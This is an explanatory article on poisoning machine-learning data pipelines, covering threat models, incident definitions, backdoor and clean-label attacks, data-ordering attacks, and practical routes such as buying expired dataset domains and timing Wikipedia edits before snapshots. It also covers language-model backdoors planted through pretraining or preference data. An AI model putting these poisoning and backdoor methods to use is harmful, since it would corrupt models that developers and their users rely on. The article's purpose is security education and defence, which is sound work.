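# Attacks on machine-learning data pipelines and what AI security incident reports should contain

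## What is a machine-learning data pipeline, and where can an attacker get in?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a spam filter, a developer collects emails, labels which of them are spam, and runs a training program that adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the filter's output matches the labels. The data pipeline is the steps people take to collect, label, clean and store the examples and feed them to a model during training, testing and use.

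A model learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. Deliberately adding or altering training data to do this is called data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. Developers now rely heavily on material from outsiders: text from the public web, models trained by other firms, and open-source libraries.

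### From web page to working model

Web text used to train a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, comes from pages that other people own. A site's owner can change its text, and so can anyone the owner lets in, such as commenters or wiki editors. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes how loosely this material is monitored. Some datasets are lists of web addresses that a curator once checked. If an owner lets an address lapse, whoever buys it decides what later downloaders receive. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of itself at known times, so an editor can slip in a change shortly before one. Raw crawls of the web have no curator.

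Labelling comes next for many systems. A label is the answer that goes with an example, and a worker who marks spam as harmless tampers with the training set just as someone who plants a forged email does. Language models need no human labels at first because they learn to predict the next word, which the text already contains. But software tags each document with a language, a topic and a quality score, and those tags help determine which documents stay in the training set.

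Cleaning then throws out a great deal. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of a stranger's text would be left. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers train, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They put test comments into saved copies of such pages, to avoid touching live sites, and ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, a public training set. Of the comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the share of crawled pages on which an attempt would succeed:

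3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section. Some platforms require an account to post, so a real campaign would probably reach fewer pages.

The commenter has no direct control over any of this. Site owners decide who may post, the crawler's operator decides what to fetch, and the model's developer picks the filters. An attacker can, however, download published filters and test drafts on them. Text that an attacker manages to put on a page still may not reach the dataset. Graf and colleagues found that automated ads, which also place text on other people's pages, fail as a route because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

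Once the text is in the developer's own storage, the people who can change it are staff, anyone else with credentials, and intruders on the network. The NSA and its partners recommend using a signed database in which every lasting edit becomes a new entry, and aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

In pretraining, the long first round of training, the model works through the whole collection. Outsiders' text affects the model at this stage, but to change the training process itself, an attacker must control the training code or a library it calls. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on smaller and more specific data. In NIST's example pipeline, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate, compare competing answers so that a second model can learn to score them, and supply prompts that the first model practises on to raise its score.

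Far fewer people can write to these later collections. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, where anybody can contribute by putting text on the web, from later stages, where tampering takes access that an ordinary web user lacks. Some outsiders can still contribute data at these later stages, though. Organisations typically gather instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors and struggle to vet it, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Others hire outside contractors, whom *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) names as a possible target for infiltration.

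After release, data from the deployed system may flow back into training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system that its operator keeps fine-tuning on data from daily operation. Users of such a system can add data to its training set. NIST reports that spammers tried to poison Gmail's spam classifier this way around 2016 by sending millions of emails. The NSA and its partners want developers to handle user feedback under the same security standards as training data.

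Developers test a model on data they have kept out of training. The staff who assemble the test set can alter it, as can the people who create any public benchmark they borrow. An attacker could alter the test set to hide a fault, but a backdoor can escape notice even when the test set is intact. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, so a tester who never uses the trigger sees a normal model.

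Finally, the model also takes in data when it is in use. Users type some of it, and many systems also fetch documents or web pages to help with an answer, which gives whoever wrote them a way into the pipeline. Fetched text affects the answers that draw on it but does not change the model's weights, unless the operator later trains on the logs.

### Data, weights, code and hardware

Few teams run the whole pipeline themselves. Most assemble a system from outside parts, which make up the AI supply chain. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting scheme for AI security incidents that divides the chain into data, model weights and code, with a separate entry for hardware. In one sample entry, a team adds 1,000 hand-labelled images of its own to a public image collection. In another, a team downloads the weights of a small Llama model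 and fine-tunes them.

Different people can tamper with each part. Whoever publishes a file of weights can plant a backdoor in it, and NIST cites research in which such backdoors survived fine-tuning by the downstream user. Attacking hardware requires closer access. Kiribuchi and colleagues list Rowhammer, in which an attacker with access to a machine's physical memory disturbs the stored bits to corrupt or leak a model.

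In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to call language models. Malicious code entered through a dependency, another package that the library relies on, and exposed credentials and keys. The attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated.

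### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists describe damage by the property that an attack breaks. Bieringer and colleagues take their definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people, organisations or processes that are not authorised to have it. One victim of the LiteLLM attack was Mercor, a startup that recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to help produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The intruders may also have taken details of how leading models are trained, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).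 The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) presents the exposure of training information as fact, which is more than the two news reports support.

Integrity means accuracy and completeness. NIST describes an attack on VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform. The service kept learning from new submissions and began to misclassify that family.

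Availability means that authorised users can reach and use a system on demand. A poisoner can attack availability directly, for example by training a model to respond to certain phrases with nonsense. Availability can also be lost as a side effect of an attack on integrity. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the people who talked to it. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline.

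### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

A threat model describes the attacker assumed in a piece of research or a defence, including what that attacker wants, knows and can access.

Attackers' goals largely correspond to the three properties, though NIST uses "privacy" where other security work uses "confidentiality". For generative systems, NIST adds the goal of getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's output. Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as everyone else. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for example knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mainly to find out how a system holds up in the worst case.

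An attacker's access determines where in the pipeline they can attack. The table below uses NIST's terms, and its last column gives examples.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some training examples | Web authors, contractors, users whose input feeds retraining |
| Model control | Change the weights | The publisher of a downloadable model, a customer of a fine-tuning service |
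| Source code control | Change the training code or its libraries | A library's maintainer, an intruder in a code repository |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that a finished model receives | Anyone who supplies those inputs |
| Resource control | Change documents that the model fetches in use | The author of a web page |
| Query access | Send inputs and read the outputs | Any user |

NIST also distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker controls the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control them, and every altered example still has a correct label. Backdoor poisoning usually requires two kinds of access, one to plant the examples during training and another to supply the trigger later.

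Published results depend heavily on these assumptions. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study is an ordinary web user with automated posting tools, who cannot tell which pages a crawler will visit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* assumes an attacker who can already rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will. A successful attack under that assumption shows what planted examples can do once they are in the training data, but not how hard it is to get them there.

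### From weakness to incident

If a team downloads training images from a list of web addresses without checking that the files are still the ones the curator saw, its pipeline has a weakness, which may never matter. The weakness becomes a vulnerability when someone could exploit it, for instance because one of the domains has expired and is for sale. Buying the domain and replacing the images is an attack. The attack fails if the team's filters discard the new images, but it leads to an incident if training on them creates a backdoor in the model and the model then misclassifies a road sign in traffic.

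Other teams may use the same list, so the lapsed domain can cause an incident at each of them, on different dates and with different damage. LiteLLM similarly caused incidents across thousands of organisations. One incident can also depend on several vulnerabilities. The road-sign incident required a missing file check, a filter that let the altered images through, and perhaps a lapse in testing, and fixing any of these might have prevented it. Bieringer and colleagues therefore keep vulnerabilities and incidents in separate records, and each record can link to several of the other kind.

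The paper's current version, from 2026, defines an AI security incident as one or more events that affect an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and result in harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition requires harm, a condition not everyone accepts, a company that finds poisoned images in its storage and deletes them before training has been attacked but has not had an AI security incident.

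Bieringer and colleagues also want evidence that someone caused the event on purpose. They exclude, for example, a user who received a wrong answer because they did not know that the system had never been trained on a particular disease. NIST likewise excludes failures caused by poor design. Accidents can be hard to tell from attacks because models also get worse when the world changes from what their training data described, which is called data drift. The NSA and its partners suggest that slow decline points to drift and abrupt change to an attacker. That is a reasonable first guess for crude poisoning, but a backdoor may not affect everyday performance, and an attacker can work slowly.

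Attacks that only use AI as a tool differ from attacks on an AI system. Phishing emails written by a chatbot, for example, harm their recipients rather than the chatbot, and Bieringer and colleagues exclude such offensive use from their scheme. The distinction is less clear when an attacker first has to defeat the chatbot's restrictions, because NIST counts that step as an attack on the AI system.

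Ordinary break-ins are harder to classify. NIST and Kiribuchi and colleagues leave them to conventional cybersecurity, generally even when the attacker steals a model, so most of the LiteLLM attack would fall outside their scope. Bieringer and colleagues' definition depends on the effect, so the Mercor breach could qualify if it exposed confidential parts of an AI system and harm followed. The OECD lists the LiteLLM attack because it counts LiteLLM itself as an AI system, which is a broad use of the term for a library that passes requests to models.

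## How does poisoned training data change what a model learns?

To steer what a model learns, an attacker has to predict which model the victim will end up with and choose the poison accordingly.

### A classifier small enough to poison by hand

Suppose a classifier stores the mean of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. Class A has training points at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has training points at 8, 9 and 10. The means are 1 and 9, so the boundary lies at 5, and a test point at 6 is assigned to B.

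An attacker now adds one point at 13 and labels it A:

mean of A = (0 + 1 + 2 + 13) / 4 = 4

boundary = (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5

The classifier now assigns the test point at 6 to A instead of B, although nobody changed that point or any of the original examples. It still classifies all six original examples correctly, so a developer who tests it on similar points will measure the same accuracy as before. The only training point it misclassifies is the planted one, because 13 is closer to 9 than to 4.

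The attacker could have used any point above 9, since that would raise A's mean past 3 and push the boundary past 6. Even if the victim discards values above 10, a point at 10 still moves the boundary to 6.125. The mean of a larger class is harder to move. If A had 300 points averaging 1, the point at 13 would shift the boundary only to about 5.02. This dilution comes from averaging and does not apply to every kind of model. In language models, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs seems to stay roughly constant as the training set grows.

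### The general problem

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

Attacker: choose δ in Δ to maximise L(V, M, θ⋆)

Victim: θ⋆ ∈ arg min over θ of L_train(D ∪ Dₚ(δ), M, θ)

"Arg min" means the value of θ that minimizes the training loss.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
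|---|---|---|
| D | The clean training examples | 0, 1, 2 in A and 8, 9, 10 in B |
| δ | What the attacker adjusts | The position of the added point |
| Δ | The adjustments open to the attacker | Any position on the line |
| Dₚ(δ) | The attacker's examples after adjustment | One point at 13 with label A |
| D ∪ Dₚ(δ) | Clean and poisoned examples together | All seven points |
| M | The type of model | Nearest class mean |
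| θ | The numbers that training sets | The two means |
| L_train | The error that training minimises | Squared distances from points to their class means |
| θ⋆ | The result of training | 4 and 9 |
| V | Clean examples on which the attacker checks the result | The point at 6, whose correct class is B |
| L | The loss that the attacker wants to raise | 1 if the model gets 6 wrong, otherwise 0 |

The attacker's loss depends on the poison δ only through θ⋆, the result of training, so the attacker has to recompute θ⋆ for each new poison. For two means that takes a line of arithmetic, but for a neural network it takes a whole training run, so practical attacks rely on approximations. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines, an older type of classifier. They repeatedly computed which way to move the poison points to raise the error on clean data, then moved them a little.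 Others extended the idea to neural networks, but in 2022 Cinà and colleagues knew of no scalable, practical way to ruin a deep network's overall accuracy. The attacks that kept labels correct had to alter a large fraction of the training set, which few outsiders could do.

Attackers often do not know D or M either. They can train a substitute model on similar data, craft poison against it, and hope the poison also works on the victim's model.

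L can measure whatever the attacker cares about. If it counts errors on all inputs, the attack is indiscriminate. "Sponge" poisoning slows the model's predictions. The 2022 survey found no poisoning attacks on privacy, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which poisoning made it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

### Wrong labels and hidden triggers

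In label flipping, the simplest attack, the attacker changes the labels of some training examples and leaves the inputs alone. In the class-mean example, relabelling the point at 8 as A gives means of 2.75 and 9.5 and a boundary of 6.125, so the test point at 6 changes class. Relabelling the point at 10 instead gives a boundary of 5.875, and the attack fails. Finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so nobody has a fast method that works in general. Attackers use rules of thumb, and random flips can do far less damage than the best ones.

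A backdoor attack changes both the label and the input. Cinà and colleagues trace the method to BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who imagined a customer paying an outside firm to train a neural network. The dishonest firm chooses a trigger, such as a small patch, and a target class. It adds the patch to a random subset of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. Almost every training image with the patch now has that label, so the model lowers its training loss by relying on the patch. The model still learns to classify images without the patch as it otherwise would, so its accuracy looks normal when the customer tests it.

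Formally, the attacker minimises two losses at once, one for ordinary errors on clean examples and one for failing to give the attacker's label to examples that carry the trigger. Later attackers made triggers harder to notice. Some spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and others used sunglasses or a smile to fool face recognition.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping and backdoor attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. From each they drew 8,000 training and 2,000 test images in ten classes. They trained three standard classifiers: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both assign weights to pixels, and a random forest, which combines the output of 100 decision trees. They then poisoned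 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner and relabelled the images as class 0. The backdoor succeeded on a test image if the classifier assigned the stamped image to class 0 when it belonged to another class.

These are the results with 20% of the training data poisoned, in per cent:

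| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
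| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100.00 |

Flipping 1,600 labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy on the digits data by seven percentage points and barely affected the random forest. The backdoor worked on every model, including the forest, and reduced accuracy only slightly. It needed far fewer than 20% of the images to be poisoned, since poisoning 5% already gave success rates between 96.67% and 100%.

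The two attacks had clearly different effects, but the small differences in the table mean little. The experiment used a single random seed, and half a point of accuracy is ten test images. The linear SVM lost more accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%, which looks like noise. The trigger was probably easy to learn, because the corner of a digit image is normally black and so almost no unpoisoned image has a white corner and a label other than 0. Even a 5% poisoning rate means 400 images, all with labels that a person could see were wrong.

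### Aiming at one input or one group

Targeted poisoning aims at particular inputs and needs no trigger. The attacker again minimises the sum of two losses, one for ordinary accuracy and one for giving the target the attacker's label. The point at 6 in the example was such a target.

Solving that problem exactly takes too much computation for a deep network. A widely used shortcut, gradient matching, relies on the gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The attacker first computes which weight changes would teach the model the wrong label for the target, then faintly alters some training images until training on them would produce nearly the same changes. The victim's model learns to misclassify the target even though that image was never in its training data.

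Subpopulation poisoning widens the target to a group of inputs, such as all those that share a feature. Cinà and colleagues describe a method by Jagielski and others in which the attacker selects a group by matching features or by clustering similar examples. The attacker then flips labels within the group, or crafts the poison using an easily computed estimate of each training point's influence. In the class-mean example, the affected group would be every input between 5 and 6.5. The attacker does not have to know exactly which input will turn up, and the method takes less computation than solving the full two-level problem, but it works better on some groups than on others.

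### Poison with correct labels

A careful labeller would catch the mislabelled point at 13. Suppose the true boundary is 5, so that no correctly labelled A can lie above it. The attacker can still add correctly labelled points close to the true boundary, but it takes four of them, at 4.9, to push the learned boundary past 6, compared with one mislabelled point.

Images give a clean-label attacker more room, because a picture can look like one thing to a person and produce the internal features of another inside a network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited this gap with a method known as feature collision. They compute the poison image p as

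p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, say a photo of a fish that the attacker wants the model to call a dog, and b is the base, an ordinary photo of a dog. The function f returns the features, the numbers the network computes just before its final decision layer. The double bars with the square stand for squared distance. The first term is small when the network's features for x are close to its features for the fish. The second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog photo, and β sets how much weight this second term gets.

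The attacker starts from the dog photo and alternates between two steps, changing the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the fish's and then pulling the image back towards the original. A human labeller still sees a dog and labels it correctly. The victim takes a pretrained network, freezes its early layers and trains only the last one. Because the poisoned image and the fish have similar features, when the last layer moves its boundary to classify the poisoned image as a dog, the fish ends up on the dog side too.

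Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 poisoning attacks on a network that classified images as dogs or fish, each with a different target and a single poison image made for it. All the attacks succeeded, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. However, the setting favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poison.

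One poison image was not enough when the victim retrained the whole network, because the early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target, which undid the collision. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisons made from different base photos and blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each. This made the model misclassify target birds as dogs about 60% of the time. In another test, with airplanes as targets, the attack succeeded on 70% of those the model classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

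### Some targets are much harder than others

Differences like the one between those airplanes are often hidden because researchers usually pick the targets of an attack at random and report the average success rate. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 airplane photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and used gradient matching to try to make networks assign each photo to each of the nine wrong classes. They repeated every attack on eight freshly trained networks, with 1% of the training images poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 combinations of photo and wrong class succeeded every time, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

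To predict which targets would be hard to attack, the researchers trained 100 networks on unpoisoned data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across every pass through the training data. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, for a total of 72,000 attacks. Among airplanes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on images that the clean networks consistently classified correctly and 93.83% of the time on images they often misclassified.

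Part of that gap may be artificial. For 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations, a clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted, so these attacks needed no poison to succeed. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when comparing wrong classes, but the count of 72,000 attacks includes them. The score is also better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, although it reached −0.511 for another attack, bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poison images. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the score failed, and in one test the targets it rated as easy were the hardest to poison.

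Feature collision did much worse in Xu and colleagues' test than it did in 2018. They froze a network trained on other images and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the easy targets and 1.2% of the hard ones, compared with 94.7% and 49.8% for bullseye polytope. The two studies used different networks, images and numbers of classes, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences, but the perfect score from 2018 is weak evidence of how the attack performs elsewhere.

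Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets. That makes sense if the attacker needs one particular input misclassified, such as a specific person's face. An attacker who is free to choose will pick an easy target, so easy targets are the defender's worst case. With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, attacks on dog photos still succeeded 66.2% of the time on easy targets and 26.3% of the time on hard ones. All these figures assume a white-box attacker, and attacks that rely on a substitute model do much worse.

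### Changing only the order

An attacker can also do damage by changing the order of the training examples without altering any of them. Neural networks can be vulnerable because they usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, in which the training program adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so the order affects what the network learns. The class-mean classifier is immune because a mean does not depend on the order of the numbers.

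Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 5, and each training example moves the weight halfway towards the example's value. If the examples are 0 and then 10, the weight goes from 5 to 2.5 to 6.25. In the opposite order, it goes from 5 to 7.5 to 3.75.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general form. After one pass through N batches, the weights are

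θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + smaller terms

where θ₁ is the starting point, η is the step size, ∇Lⱼ is the gradient for batch j, and ∇∇Lⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches that came before it, so it depends on the order. In the one-weight example, the first sum is zero and the second term is +1.25 or −1.25, which accounts for the whole difference. Random shuffling normally keeps such effects from building up in one direction.

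The attacker's code has to sit between the stored data and the training program, for example in the disk, the operating system or the data loader. During the first pass, it leaves the order of the data unchanged and trains a substitute model on the same batches. It then ranks the examples by the substitute's loss and serves them in a harmful order, such as from easiest to hardest. On CIFAR-10, regrouping the examples across batches cut the best test accuracy from 90.51% to as little as 26.13%. The model reached that best accuracy in the first pass, before the attack began, and later passes left it close to guessing. Reordering whole batches without changing their contents reduced accuracy only to between 78% and 80%, and had almost no effect on a model that classified news articles.

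Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine images. The attacker calculates how a batch of poisoned images would change the weights, then searches the clean data for images that would change them in nearly the same way. The attack therefore involves selecting examples as well as ordering them. The trigger worked 91% of the time (± 13) for an attacker with access to the model and 68% (± 19) for one without, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. Checking the stored dataset for tampering would reveal nothing, because every file in it is intact. But the attacker must run code inside the data loader, which requires having already broken into the victim's systems, and most poisoners have far less access.

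### Poisoning image generators

An image generator learns to produce pictures that resemble its training set, so an attacker tries to change its output by changing what that set contains, rather than by moving a class boundary as in an attack on a classifier.

Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, put a backdoor in ControlNet, an add-on that lets users steer an image generator with a sketch or outline. They stamped their company's logo on some training photos, extracted the outlines, and paired those outlines with a fixed sexually explicit image or similar unwanted content. A user who later supplied an outline containing the logo would get something close to that image, regardless of the written prompt. With 10 poisoned examples among 1,000, the attack succeeded between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and the version of the generator. Adding more poisoned data did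 not reliably raise the success rate. In one configuration, the rate was 98% with 1% poisoned data, 74% with 5%, and 92% with 10%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

Lapid and Dubin describe an attacker who controls only some of the data. But in their experiments, they stopped training once the backdoor worked on every image in a validation set, which only the person running the training could do. Their results therefore apply better to an attacker who trains a poisoned add-on and publishes it for download than to one who slips images into a stranger's dataset.

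Associative poisoning leaves every picture looking normal and changes which features appear together. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, define it for two yes-or-no features. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of images with neither feature, only the second, only the first, and both. The attacker changes them to

a + ε, b − ε, c − ε, d + ε

Each feature on its own is exactly as common as before, because the increases and decreases cancel out. A positive ε makes the features appear together more often, and a negative ε makes them do so less often.

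Mohus and colleagues poisoned CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to link two features, "high cheekbones" and "male". They made the largest change that kept the overall proportions of men and of people with high cheekbones the same. Men without high cheekbones had made up about 29% of the training set, and portraits were replaced until none remained. For each set-up, they trained ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data, then used automatic classifiers to label the features in the generated faces. Poisoning raised the correlation between the two features from −0.135 to 0.440 with one type of generator, and from −0.063 to 0.161 with another. The pictures looked no worse, and a standard measure of image quality hardly changed.

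This took 70,170 poisoned portraits, or 58% of the training set. In a separate test with a different pair of features, the effect became statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. Results were also weaker for food photos and average colours. An attempt to link olive oil with eggs in food photos moved the correlation only from −0.143 to −0.117. When the attackers tried to link average colours instead of yes-or-no features, only one of six attempts on the first generator had a significant effect.

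Mohus and colleagues argue that a victim could not realistically check every pair of features. This is convincing for unlabelled features, since an attacker could pick any of them, but much less so for labelled ones. A dataset with 40 labels has only 780 pairs, which a computer can count in moments, though the victim also needs a trustworthy earlier copy to compare the counts with.

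## How do attackers get data into a training set, and how much do they need?

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get it there. They found two cheap methods that don't require guessing which pages a crawler will visit.

### Buying an address that a dataset still lists

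Curators of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because hosting the pictures would be expensive and could raise privacy or copyright problems. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures there for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different things at the same address.

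In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired domains were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets. The figures in its last two columns are minimums. "Buyable" means the share of images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
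| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

For about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of any of these datasets, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets tend to contain more lapsed domains, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

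To count the downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that reached them. They answered each request with an error message instead of a picture. They excluded visitors who requested only a few of the listed pictures or who mostly requested something else. That left more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The owner of a domain controls the picture but not the caption, so attackers have to find image addresses whose captions already contain the words they need. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then used the altered copy to train a model that matches pictures to text. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended. Attempts to make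 a safety filter flag a chosen picture as explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. The curator publishes a hash with each address, and the downloader discards any picture that does not match its hash. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes, and nearly all download scripts ignored PubFig's hashes.

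Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners often resize and recompress pictures, and a strict check rejects these changes just as it rejects an attack. A looser fingerprint would still match after small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches it too.

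### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so developers train on its periodic snapshots. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot that captures a malicious edit keeps it even after an editor removes it from the live site.

The English edition starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, which takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, publishes the start time, and the pace hardly varies from one snapshot to the next. An attacker can therefore estimate when the programs will reach an article:

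expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)

If the programs copied an article nine hours into the last snapshot, they will copy it about nine hours into this one. Wikipedia does not publish when each article is copied, but Carlini and colleagues worked out the times by checking which edits appeared in the snapshot. They call the attack frontrunning.

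An edit that comes too late misses the snapshot, and one that comes too early gives editors time to remove it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot on average, and that about 32% of reversions take longer than that. With the best lead time, malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles would end up in the snapshot. They calculated this from edit histories and made no edits themselves. The figure ignores blocked accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably manage less. On the other hand, it assumes only one attempt per article. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

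Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would have roughly a 2.5 in 24 chance, or about 10%, of entering the snapshot. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

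### Labellers, users and commenters

Contractors could tamper with the answers they write or rank for fine-tuning, though *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that little research has examined how feasible this is. A lone infiltrator might not have enough influence. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons between answers failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request. One of a hundred contractors with equal workloads would supply 1% of the comparisons.

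Users who rate a chatbot's answers supply similar data if the operator trains on the ratings. If the same threshold applies to these ratings, attackers would need an organised campaign to reach it, like the spammers' attack on Gmail's filter.

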